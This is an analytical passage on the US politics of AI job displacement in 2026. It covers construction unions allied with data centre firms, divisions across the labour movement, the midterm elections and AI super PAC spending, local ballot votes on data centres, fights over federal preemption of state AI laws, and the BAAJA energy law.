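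Data centres make up only 2.3% of national construction spending. But without them, private non-residential construction spending in June 2026 would have been nearly 8% lower than a year earlier, according to *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). So the gains are concentrated in particular trades and places while other work is scarce, which is when Olson would expect a group to fight hardest.

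In return, the companies get political help. Levy describes unions opposing a data centre moratorium in Maine and proposed standards in Illinois, and defending a sales tax exemption in Virginia. In September, OpenAI, the data centre operator QTS and the investors Blackstone and SoftBank joined five construction unions in the American Infrastructure Alliance. Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, reports that the alliance plans campaigns in seven states and wants to agree standards with officials to prevent moratoriums.

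Union leaders justify the alliance partly by arguing that refusing the work would achieve nothing. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Levy that the data centres "would still be getting built". The argument is convincing for one union acting alone, since a contractor could hire non-union labour, but weaker for all the construction unions acting together, particularly where residents are already blocking projects. McManus's union has members on over 90% of American data centre projects, by its own count, so a joint refusal would at least cause delays.

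The alliance may also be temporary. Building data centres takes more labour than maintaining them, just as, in Beaudry and colleagues' model, installing a new technology takes more cognitive work than running it. Once construction slows, electricians will have less reason to defend the companies, even if AI use keeps growing.

Some members are already unhappy. Labor Notes, a magazine that often sides with rank-and-file members against union officers, interviewed people from nine locals that build data centres. They complained of 58-hour weeks, and an apprentice in Ohio described sites with almost no fully trained electricians to learn from. Two interviewees used pseudonyms because officers didn't want members to criticise the projects publicly. Nine locals aren't a representative sample, but the interviews suggest that a union's official position may not match what its members think. Labor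 Notes also reports that a few senior officers have begun to compromise under local pressure.

### Other unions and the federation above them

Most unions outside construction gain no work from data centres, and their positions vary more than the industry model suggests. AFSCME, the main union of state and local government staff, passed the resolution *Data Centers* (2026) in August. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) covers the Teamsters, who represent truck drivers. The other positions below come from Bloomberg Law, Labor Notes and Mills Rodrigo.

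| Union | Data centres | AI at work |
|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Endorses a national moratorium | Opposes AI that monitors nurses or replaces their judgement |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Wants a slowdown, but had not formally endorsed the moratorium by June | Wants rules against monitoring and displacement |
| OPEIU (office staff) | Its president wants unions to unite against construction | Opposes AI for surveillance, automation and fighting unions |
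| AFSCME | Opposes public subsidies; local branches should consider backing moratoriums | Passed a separate resolution |
| American Federation of Teachers | Doesn't support a moratorium | Wants safeguards; trains teachers with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Teamsters | No position reported | Want a human "safety operator" in robotaxis and driverless trucks |

How AI affects a union's members predicts its position better than whether they are blue-collar or white-collar. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes the two groups as increasingly on opposite sides, which would fit a class model in which AI cheapens cognitive work and leaves manual workers relatively better off. But the Teamsters, who are mostly blue-collar, are among the strongest opponents of driverless vehicles, and some hotel and home care locals have joined campaigns against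 data centres. The teachers' union, whose members have degrees, works with AI companies.

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, appeared beside Senator Bernie Sanders when he called for the moratorium in April, but then said that the union was asking only for safeguards and was deferring to the AFL-CIO. The American Association of University Professors, an affiliate of her union, endorsed the moratorium.

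The AFL-CIO is a federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million members, including both electricians and nurses. Its June 2026 convention addressed the conflict between these groups by adopting a resolution with demands for each. In *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), delegates demanded that companies build and run data centres with union labour and pay their fair share of energy and water costs, but did not ask for a moratorium. For other workers, they demanded limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, a stronger safety net, and a duty on employers to bargain over how they develop and deploy AI.

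This package works as long as unions treat data centres and workplace AI as separate subjects. OPEIU's president, Tyler Turner, rejects that separation because data centres make possible the technology that threatens his members. Whether he is right depends on how much local limits would slow AI rather than move construction elsewhere. The flight attendants' leader, Sara Nelson, has also said the resolution falls short. But Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that it passed easily.

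Members seem to agree more about workplace rules than about data centres. Arbetsvärlden's *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026) reports that 95% of respondents to an AFL-CIO survey in spring 2026 opposed using AI in hiring or to monitor people at work. The AFL-CIO is campaigning on the subject and has an interest in a high number, and the questions may have encouraged one, but opposition this high leaves little room for a split between occupations.

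### What bargaining rights would and wouldn't do

American employers must bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions. Whether this duty covers a decision to install a new technology, or only its effects on staff, is often disputed. The AFL-CIO wants it to cover both. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 brief in a series with the federation's technology institute, recommends the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form unions. It also cites existing contracts that limit surveillance and protect some workers against displacement.

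One weakness of bargaining as a response to a cascade is low union membership. Only 5.9% of private sector workers outside construction belonged to unions in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law, so most junior analysts and insurance clerks would gain nothing from stronger contracts unless many more workplaces unionised.

Contracts also tend to protect people who already have jobs. A bank that has agreed not to lay anybody off can still stop recruiting, and American payroll data suggest that employment of young people in AI-exposed jobs has fallen through reduced hiring. A no-layoff clause could even increase the pressure on new graduates, because a firm that can't lay off existing staff can only cut jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled. A union concerned about a cascade would need to bargain over the number of posts. The AFL-CIO resolution does something like this for the public sector by demanding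 that governments not use technology as an excuse to eliminate positions.

### Professions with a licence

The law reserves some of the work of lawyers, doctors and accountants for people with a licence, a protection that most graduates lack. These professions can use it to keep out AI or to keep out other people, and the two uses have opposite effects on a cascade.

Suppose a state produces 1,000 law graduates a year and needs 1,000 new lawyers. AI then cuts demand, so only 900 find work as lawyers, at somewhat lower pay, and the other 100 take office jobs. If the profession makes its exam harder so that only 800 qualify, it protects lawyers' pay but pushes 200 graduates into office jobs. If it instead persuades the state to keep AI out of legal work, demand stays at 1,000 and all the graduates work as lawyers, but clients pay more.

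Strict licensing also keeps workers from moving up. Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, in which AI lets the number of lawyers more than double, assumes that paralegals can become lawyers once AI has taught them enough. A bar exam and three years of law school would stop most of them. Strict licensing can therefore harm the clerk by adding to the graduates competing for her job and by keeping her from moving into a better one.

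Professional bodies have so far asked mainly for control over how their members use AI. The American Bar Association's ethics opinion of July 2024 allows lawyers to use generative AI if they understand its limits, protect clients' secrets and bill only for time they actually spend. The American Medical Association wants doctors to oversee AI in care and to have limited liability for its mistakes. It has also tried for years to restrict other workers, by campaigning against letting nurse practitioners do more of doctors' work. Illinois went further in restricting AI in August 2025, when it barred AI from providing therapy, a ban the state's social workers' association supported.

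Accountants, by contrast, have moved to make entry easier. In 2025, after years of worry about too few candidates, their main American body endorsed a new route to the licence that replaces a fifth year of study with an extra year of work experience. Professions don't always restrict entry, and the number of people who want to join probably affects the decision. A cascade would bring more applicants to any profession that still offered secure work, which would weaken the case for making entry easier.

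Licensing may also protect senior professionals more than junior ones. Most rules require a qualified person to take responsibility for the work, but not to do all of it. A partner in a law firm can let AI draft a contract and then sign it off. The firm can then hire fewer juniors and still be protected from AI companies that would like to advise clients directly. Partners and juniors could therefore want opposite rules, even though they hold the same licence. National Nurses United, whose members are mostly employees, has been much more hostile to AI than the bodies that represent lawyers or doctors, many of whom own their practices or manage others. With so few professions to compare, this pattern could be a coincidence.

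### Employers who buy AI and companies that sell it

AI companies and their business customers both want AI to spread, but they don't want all the same rules. They disagree first of all about price. If AI does the work of an analyst who costs a bank $80,000 a year, the bank would like to pay $5,000 for it and the AI company would like to charge $75,000.

*Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, a December 2026 article in the left-wing magazine *In These Times*, argues that the industry depends on winning this contest. Anthropic's filing for its share sale implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, based largely on what knowledge workers earn worldwide. The article also cites a calculation by *The Economist* that AI needs about $3 trillion of revenue by 2030 to earn a normal return, a sum close to a fifth of what all American workers are paid. A potential market is an upper limit,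 not a forecast, and some of the revenue could come from new products instead of lost wages. But a company that has told investors it can sell substitutes for labour has a reason to oppose rules that require employers to keep people in those jobs.

Employers and AI companies also face different rules:

- **Workplace AI rules** fall on the employer, who has to give notice, keep records or bargain. The AI company loses only if the employer buys less.
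- **Frontier safety rules** fall on the AI company. A bank might welcome audits that make the product more reliable, unless they delay it or raise its price.
- **Liability** is a direct conflict. If a hiring tool discriminates, the employer wants to blame whoever built it, and the builder wants to blame whoever used it.

Colorado's 2024 AI law put duties on both developers and the organisations that use their systems. In August 2025 its legislators failed to agree on how to divide liability between the two, and postponed the law. Developers and users are closer on federal preemption, since neither group wants fifty different state laws.

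Other employers have little connection with AI but could still gain from a cascade. An insurance office, for example, gains if it can hire a graduate as a clerk without paying more. It would oppose a ban on requiring degrees but has no strong reason to defend AI companies. Manufacturers that use a lot of electricity have a reason to oppose AI companies, because data centres compete for the same power. These predictions are based on each firm's likely costs, and there is much less direct evidence of what these employers want than of what unions want.

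### European unions and algorithmic management

The European Trade Union Confederation has campaigned for an EU law on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign work, monitor and score staff, or help decide whom to hire and dismiss. European unions have already won a narrower law, the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which covers people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. It requires human oversight of automated decisions and bans dismissal by algorithm alone. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

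The unions want similar protection for all workers. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to draft such a measure. The Commission planned a Quality Jobs Act for late 2026 and consulted unions and employers on whether it should cover algorithmic management. No general law is in force yet, and employers' federations argue that existing rules on data protection and AI are enough.

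A general law on algorithmic management suits a federation of many unions because it covers analysts, clerks and warehouse staff without harming construction workers. It is also the part of the AFL-CIO's programme that American unions agree on. But it would do little to stop a cascade from starting, because a bank that stops hiring junior staff is not making an automated decision about anyone.

### What a cascade would change inside unions

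If a cascade grew, more graduates would take jobs in workplaces that have a union or could form one. Barnichon and Zylberberg estimate that graduates stay in low-skill jobs for about five years, which suggests that many would be there long enough to vote on a contract or stand for union office. They might push a clerical union to care about AI in banks, which its other members have no reason to notice. They might also put promotion ahead of pay for the lowest-paid workers. Nobody seems to have measured whether union workplaces have taken in more graduates since 2022.

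Jaz Brisack's case is the best-known example of a highly educated union organiser in a low-paid job, but it is a poor guide to the effects of AI-driven skill downgrading. Brisack, a Rhodes scholar, helped to start the Starbucks union campaign in Buffalo in 2021 while working there as a barista, but took the job in order to organise. The campaign also began before ChatGPT.

Graduates who take less skilled jobs could make it harder for unions to protect pay. Suppose a contract guarantees clerks $25 an hour when similar offices pay $20. The employer can't cut the rate during the contract, so the cascade first changes who gets hired. When the contract expires, the employer has a longer queue of qualified applicants, and American law generally lets firms hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay. This weakens the union's threat to strike, even if no graduate ever crosses a picket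 line. The prediction follows from standard bargaining theory, but no study has tested it in AI-exposed workplaces.

Office workers might also form their own unions, especially experienced staff who still have jobs to protect. A group of Meta's employees in the UK has begun a union drive, according to a newsletter from the TUC, the British union federation. In the United States, flyers in Meta's offices urged staff to protest against plans to track their mouse movements to train AI agents. Both cases involve current employees of a technology company, and the American complaint was about surveillance, not lost jobs.

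The AFL-CIO announced a target at a convention of organising two million more workers within five years, according to the NYC CLC, New York City's federation of unions. That would increase its membership by about 13%. Until office workers join unions in much larger numbers, the American unions with the most to offer politicians in a fight over AI will include those building its data centres.

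## Exposed places, parties and the 2026 fight over federal AI law

Import competition changed elections partly because the people it hurt lived close together, often in districts that either party could win. The workers most exposed to AI also live close together, but mostly in and around big cities that already vote Democratic, so politicians have less reason to compete for their votes. The clearest votes on AI in 2026 were about data centres, not jobs.

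### Where exposed workers live

Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*, scored American counties' exposure to AI for Brookings using Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. In each occupation's score, tasks that users hand over to the model count twice as much as tasks they work through with it. A county's score is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by employment. Two counties with the same mix of jobs therefore get the same score, even if employers in one have never bought an AI system.

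Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, though Kamala Harris won only about one county in seven nationwide. Those 62 hold 75% of the 100 counties' population. Between 14% and 19% of their workers have jobs with tasks that AI could handle and that people already use it more to automate than to assist with. The list includes Manhattan, San Francisco and the counties that contain Seattle and Minneapolis.

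The share of workers who are exposed differs modestly between states, from 13% to 17% in Massachusetts, New York, California and the Washington, DC area to 10% to 11% in Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota. Exposure to import competition varied more from place to place because a single industry could dominate a town. Among the 2024 swing states, Arizona and Georgia rank in the top 15 for exposure, Nevada ranks last, and the others fall in between.

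Angelo (2026), in *Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt*, reports on a second map, the American AI Jobs Risk Index from the Fletcher School at Tufts University. Its researchers analysed 784 occupations and estimate that 9.3 million jobs and about $200 billion of income are vulnerable. In an extreme scenario, where AI can replace much more labour, the lost income reaches $1.5 trillion. Places such as San Jose, Seattle, Boston and New York face 3.5 times the job loss of traditional manufacturing regions and over five times the income loss.

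Bhaskar Chakravorti, who led the research, thinks the politics will depend on the suburbs of Philadelphia, Atlanta, Phoenix and Detroit, because they lie in swing states. He calls the suburbs of big metropolitan areas the "Wired Belt" and predicts that their office workers, if they organise, will become a stronger political force than any in recent decades. He says they are good at writing and data analysis and "know their congressman's phone number".

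The swing-state income figure behind this prediction doesn't fit with the $200 billion total. Chakravorti puts a sixth of the 9.3 million vulnerable jobs in swing states, with $119.5 billion of income. That works out to about $77,000 per job there, which would leave only about $10,000 per vulnerable job elsewhere. The swing-state figure probably comes from a more severe scenario than the total does.

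Chakravorti is right that small numbers of voters can decide a presidential election, as Donald Trump won Wisconsin by roughly 29,000 votes in 2024. But the office workers in these suburbs mostly still have jobs, and few belong to a union. Chakravorti expects them to reward whichever party offers investment in skills and a plan for the transition. But in Knotz's survey, graduates who felt replaceable were less supportive of spending on training than other graduates, and more supportive of compensation.

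### From a map to a vote

County results can't tell us how exposed workers voted. If a county has 100 voters, 15 of them in exposed jobs, and 60 vote Democratic, those 60 could include all 15 exposed workers or none of them, because the other 85 voters could supply either 45 or 60 Democratic votes.

Muro and colleagues warn that they have found only a correlation, and that highly educated places have other, older reasons to vote Democratic. They also cite research in which AI adoption created jobs, attracted educated workers and benefited Democrats. An exposed place could therefore vote Democratic because AI has been good for it so far.

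The map also covers only the 2024 election. The economists who studied Chinese imports compared how each place voted before and after the shock, which is a much better test of whether anyone changed sides. A similar comparison for 2026 would show whether exposed suburbs moved further than other places with as many graduates, but no such study appears to exist yet.

Because exposure is highest in safely Democratic places, discontent there could change which Democrats win without changing which party holds the seat. Something similar happened with Chinese imports, when exposed districts outside majority-white areas tended to replace moderate Democrats with liberal ones. In Manhattan or San Francisco, the main contest for a candidate who promises tough workplace AI rules would be the Democratic primary.

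A cascade makes it even harder to locate the people affected. The exposure scores show where analysts work, but a clerk who loses a job to a graduate who would otherwise have become an analyst may live in a cheaper county, or in the town where the graduate moved back in with her parents. Nobody has mapped where these displaced clerks live.

### How politicians have positioned themselves

The Trump administration has mostly tried to remove obstacles for the AI industry. On 11 December 2025 the president signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*, the order also promised to recommend to Congress a single federal framework that would override those laws. The White House published a four-page framework on 20 March 2026. According to Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption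 Trap*, it covers children's safety, data centres, intellectual property, censorship, innovation and workforce development, and asks Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens".

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has also gone to court. In April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act. According to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), the Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Within three more days the court had fully blocked enforcement, and by June Colorado's legislators were advancing a narrower replacement for the law.

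Other Republicans want the states to keep their powers. A week before Trump's order, Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, proposed a state "bill of rights" on AI and limits on data centres. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* that preemption without federal standards would let AI companies escape responsibility for harm. According to *The BAAJA Data Center Trap* (Symons, 2026), Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, now spends 75% of his time fighting data centres and AI.

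Republicans who support the build-out tell voters worried about work that AI may replace some office jobs, but that people will be needed to build data centres and power plants. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for training electricians and heating and cooling technicians for this. Construction unions agree that the work is real, but it is less clear whether displaced office workers could take it. An apprenticeship usually lasts several years, and most clerks are women, while about nine in ten construction workers are men. Construction could still help indirectly while it continues, because a warehouse worker who becomes an apprentice leaves a warehouse job open for someone else.

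Democrats began 2026 divided over AI. In January, Axios (2026) described the party as choosing between a populist message about workers and tech billionaires and a friendlier one about innovation. Advocacy groups objected that the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI had close ties to the industry. By August, the party still had almost no party line on AI, according to Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026).

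The party's left has been more specific. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to impose one. The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s* describes both Sanders and Abdul El-Sayed, who later won Michigan's Senate race, as favouring regulation and public ownership of AI. NOTUS reports that the Working Families Party, a small party allied with progressive Democrats, wants a moratorium and a federal job for anyone AI displaces. In August Representatives Greg Casar and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill to protect workers from mass displacement.

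Sanders and Bannon agree about data centres but are unlikely to agree on a job guarantee or public ownership. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) presents them as the oddest pair in a growing backlash.

### Money in the midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, counts 256 Democrats to 169 Republicans in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with a few races undecided. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and the time children spend with chatbots.

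Most of the political money spent on AI went through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts their spending for or against particular candidates at $72.3 million by 6 November. The industry's side spent $27.9 million, and the groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million, about 60% more. Leading the Future, the main industry group, raised over $100 million in 2025 and finished with more than $20 million unspent.

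| Groups | Main donors | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Lost all three competitive races it chose, by Gage's count |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI company staff, teachers' and professors' unions, Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

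Workers funded very little of this spending. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's parent organisation, so the two largest networks both relied on money from AI companies or the people who run and fund them. The two networks disagree mainly about frontier safety rules and preemption. Only the third group has unions among its donors.

Leading the Future made its biggest general election bet in the South Carolina Senate race (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, depending on the source, to support the Republican Darline Graham. The Democrat Annie Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

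Reports that tech money lost badly in the midterms often combine AI spending with cryptocurrency spending. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the two industries' spending at $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto, and finds that most of the money spent in competitive races backed losing candidates.

Gage credits the two groups that opposed industry-friendly candidates with 11 wins out of 11, but that record is weaker evidence of their influence than it looks. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so his defeat is counted twice and the wins cover ten candidates. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the groups' spending from that of the Democratic wave.

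Public First's results come close to a test of the two explanations because the network spent on candidates of both parties for the same cause. All four of the Democrats Gage names won, and four of the five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Public First backed the Republican Scott Singer while Leading the Future backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, and Moskowitz won. If AI money or AI policy had decided these races, support from a safety group should have helped Republicans too, so party seems to have mattered much more.

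### Data centres on the ballot

Local votes on data centres were about AI, or at least its buildings. By Gage's count, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Labor Notes counts 45 wins out of 46 for opponents of data centres. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) gives the examples of Edgewater, Florida, which wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, which set financial and operating conditions for big developers that want tax breaks.

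These places aren't typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot when residents already oppose or fear a project. A national vote would almost certainly be closer. The results still have practical effects. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs told investors after the election to expect short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity.

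### Whether AI decided the election

Hashim, who edits the AI policy newsletter Transformer, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But Chow (2026) says in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped fuel Democratic victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* also credits the wins partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

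Polls can support either view, depending on the question. In a New York Times/Siena poll in October, voters named the most important issue for their vote in their own words. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, which ranked joint 19th, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports both results. But in NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

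A voter who cares most about prices can also honestly call data centres a major factor, especially if she blames them for her electricity bill. Neither answer shows whether she would have voted differently without AI, so the 56% is poor evidence that AI changed the result.

Campaign staff took AI seriously enough to spend scarce money on it. Tech Oversight, one of the groups arguing that AI mattered in the election, analysed the guidance that House Democrats' campaign committee posts online for friendly outside groups. Hashim and colleagues report that the guidance mentioned AI and data centres in almost half of the key contests, often to attack Republicans for backing $80 billion in tax breaks for developers. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising, just behind foreign policy. One advertisement in Montana featured a safety researcher, Paul Christiano,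 warning that AI might cause human extinction.

Hashim and colleagues conclude that AI fed into wider worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills, all of which favoured Democrats. That fits the evidence better than either extreme. It also means AI's influence on the election would be hard to measure even with perfect data, because one vote can express opposition to both high bills and AI.

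### The fight over preemption

In mid-2025 some Republicans tried to preempt state AI regulation for ten years, then cut the period to five and tied it to broadband grants. The proposal would have taken away most state rules and put nothing in their place. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

On 4 June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would require developers of the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three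 Years* (2026).

The exchange satisfied few people outside the industry. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and Tech Times also mentions unions and consumer groups among the critics. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group told the draft's authors it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The effect on workers would depend a lot on what counts as a law on AI development. A law that makes companies test a frontier model before release clearly regulates development, but one that makes an insurance office give notice before software takes over its clerks' work regulates use, so it might survive. Colorado's original act covered both developers and users, and a judge would have to decide how much of such a law the override removed. For three years, any state trying to regulate hiring software through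 the companies that build it could face the same question.

Obernolte and Trahan also have a bill before the House, the FRONTIER Act. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models and a narrower override of state laws. Democrats can set the agenda but can't pass a bill alone. With 55 senators, they would need five Republicans to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives to override him. Hashim thinks Trump could sign a strong bill, because he hates losing and the industry has begun to soften its opposition.

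Democrats may also struggle to agree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, describe several camps, and one party insider told them there was no plan, only "various tribes warring in the dark". Progressives around Sanders want moratoriums and protection for workers, while business-friendly members prefer agreements in which developers pay local communities. Others want the audits and chip export limits that safety groups ask for, and some would start with easier measures such as disclosure rules and limits on addictive features aimed at children.

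### Preemption as the new NAFTA

Tom Perriello, a former Democratic congressman, made the boldest link between preemption and lost work in *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (2026). He published it in September while running for Congress in southern Virginia. Baratta (2026) called the race tight in *Can Tom Perriello Win Back His Old Seat, 18 Years Later?*

Perriello's evidence is what voters told him. He had planned to spend the first few months of his campaign talking about groceries, rent, health care and childcare, without mentioning AI. He writes that in his first week people, including parents, asked him about AI at every event. This is useful evidence because the voters raised the subject themselves. But people who attend a candidate's events are more political than most, and Perriello had long cared about AI and was trying to win a seat. Voters who ask about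 AI also may not have a view on which level of government should regulate it.

The comparison with NAFTA is most useful as a warning to politicians. Voters could connect NAFTA to a specific date and the president who signed it, and some turned against the Democrats before many jobs could have been lost. It would be as easy to blame someone for a federal law that stopped states from regulating AI, even if the law had little effect on employment. A president who signed it shortly before a wave of office layoffs would be politically vulnerable.

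The economic comparison with NAFTA is weak. NAFTA removed tariffs that had protected particular industries, so economists could calculate how much each county stood to lose. State AI laws protect few jobs today, so overriding them would expose few workers directly. The loss would come later, if states would otherwise have passed strong workplace AI rules. Nobody can say how many states would have done so, or whether such rules would have saved many jobs.

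### The energy law that passed instead

The first big federal law after the election, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), concerned power lines and permits. It speeds up approval of energy projects. It doesn't override state AI laws, though both sides have argued over it as a law about AI.

Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the bill in September. It passed the Senate on 19 November by 62 votes to 33, with 15 Democrats in favour and two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds, against (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The House passed it on 1 December by 249 votes to 176 (Boudreaux, 2026, *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*). Trump had signed it by 3 December.

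The law directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. States can use the money to lower bills for existing customers. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the Democratic sponsors, cites a power consultancy's estimate that data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, some $35 billion more than under the old rules.

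Heinrich's announcement also promised over 100,000 jobs, which is close to the Republican construction argument. Even if displaced office workers took all of those jobs, that would replace only about 1% of the 9.3 million jobs in the Tufts index. The index may prove far too high, but even if it is ten times too high, the new jobs would cover only about a tenth of the true number.

The bill's supporters included the White House and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby, according to the opposition campaign *No Dirty Data Center Deal*. Environmental groups objected to its weaker reviews for pipelines and power plants. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry and argued that it takes away the few powers that local, state and tribal governments have over data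 centres. This is also preemption, but of decisions about land and power lines rather than rules on software.

On 3 December the Senate agreed without a recorded vote to S. 5848, a follow-up bill that would amend the law to exempt some data centres from paying for grid upgrades. The exemption would cover data centres that mainly provide internet access or communications. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, warns that this might include cloud computing and chatbots such as ChatGPT, though it calls the effect uncertain. Johnson (2026), in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, expects the House to vote on about 8 December, when the bill will need a two-thirds majority.

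Democrats who voted for BAAJA may have given their opponents an argument for 2028. Symons reports that Kevin Roberts, the president of the Heritage Foundation, told Republicans after the election that they had made an "underappreciated mistake" on data centres and let the left take the issue from them. If Republicans now turn against data centres, they can point out that 15 Democratic senators voted to speed up the power supply, although nearly all Republican senators did too.

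### Jobs, bills, children and safety

Electricity bills and the siting of data centres had the clearest effect on what governments did in 2026. They led to nearly all the direct votes on AI and the one federal law. Axios noted in August that AI was not a top issue for most voters except through its link to power costs. People can see what they owe for electricity each month and where a data centre would be built, but a graduate who misses out on a job can't be sure that AI was the reason.

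AI safety concerns influenced political spending and draft legislation more than they influenced voters. Public First and its donors want binding rules for the most powerful models, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft is mostly about those models. Both parties' campaigns and the White House framework addressed protecting children, so it is one of the few subjects on which a divided government might agree.

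Jobs came up in campaigns everywhere but had the least effect on federal law. WilmerHale expects Democratic committees to investigate chip exports, military AI, cyberattacks and how companies test their models, but doesn't list displaced workers. The Casar–Jacobs bill is the main exception in Congress. Voters worried about work may also have used the data centre measures to object to AI in general, since the same ballots had no workplace AI rule.

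Researchers could check this with the ballot results. If people voted mainly about bills and noise, opposition should have been strongest where electricity prices had risen most or a project was closest. If they also voted about work, opposition should have been stronger in towns with more office workers exposed to AI, after allowing for prices and distance. The answer would be rough, because there were only about 40 measures, nearly half of them in one state. The NBC exit poll wouldn't give a better answer, because its question combined AI and data centres.

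## Which coalitions could form, and for which rules

A cascade would leave graduates and clerks with grievances but few organisations of their own, so they would need allies. The table gives predictions of how seven groups would react to the five kinds of rule, based on what each group stands to gain or lose and on any public position it has taken.

| Group | Frontier safety rules | Workplace AI rules | Preemption | Limits on data centres | Compensation |
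|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downgraded graduates | Unclear: would not reopen junior jobs | Support: could keep junior jobs open | Unclear: few follow it, though it could void state workplace rules | Unclear: they may resent AI companies but would gain no job | Support, if people with no work record qualify |
| Displaced less-educated workers | Unclear: no visible link to their loss | Unclear: would gain, but may not blame AI | Unclear: remote from their loss | Unclear: lower bills, but less building work | Support: they need income soon |
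| Building trades | Unclear: harmless unless it slows building | Support: costs them no work | Unclear: other unions object, their business partners gain | Oppose: data centres are their work | Support: members need benefits between projects |
| Licensed professions | Unclear: outside their field | Support for rules that reserve work for them | Oppose: states issue their licences | Unclear: little at stake | Unclear: they might pay more than they receive |
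| Employers that buy AI | Unclear: safer products, but dearer or later | Oppose: the cost falls on them | Support: one law instead of fifty | Unclear: dearer AI, but more power for factories | Unclear: depends on who pays |
| AI developers | Unclear: they disagree with each other | Oppose: employers would buy less | Support, though they disagree on terms | Oppose: they need the computing power | Support: leaves their products alone |
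| Safety advocates | Support: their main aim | Unclear: little effect on the most dangerous models | Oppose, unless strict federal tests come with it | Unclear: they disagree about a pause | Unclear: seldom a priority |

Compensation has four likely supporters and no certain opponents, but that would change once a bill specified who would pay. Workplace AI rules have three likely supporters and two rich, well-organised opponents. Frontier safety rules wouldn't hurt most of these groups, but only safety advocates have a strong reason to fight for them.

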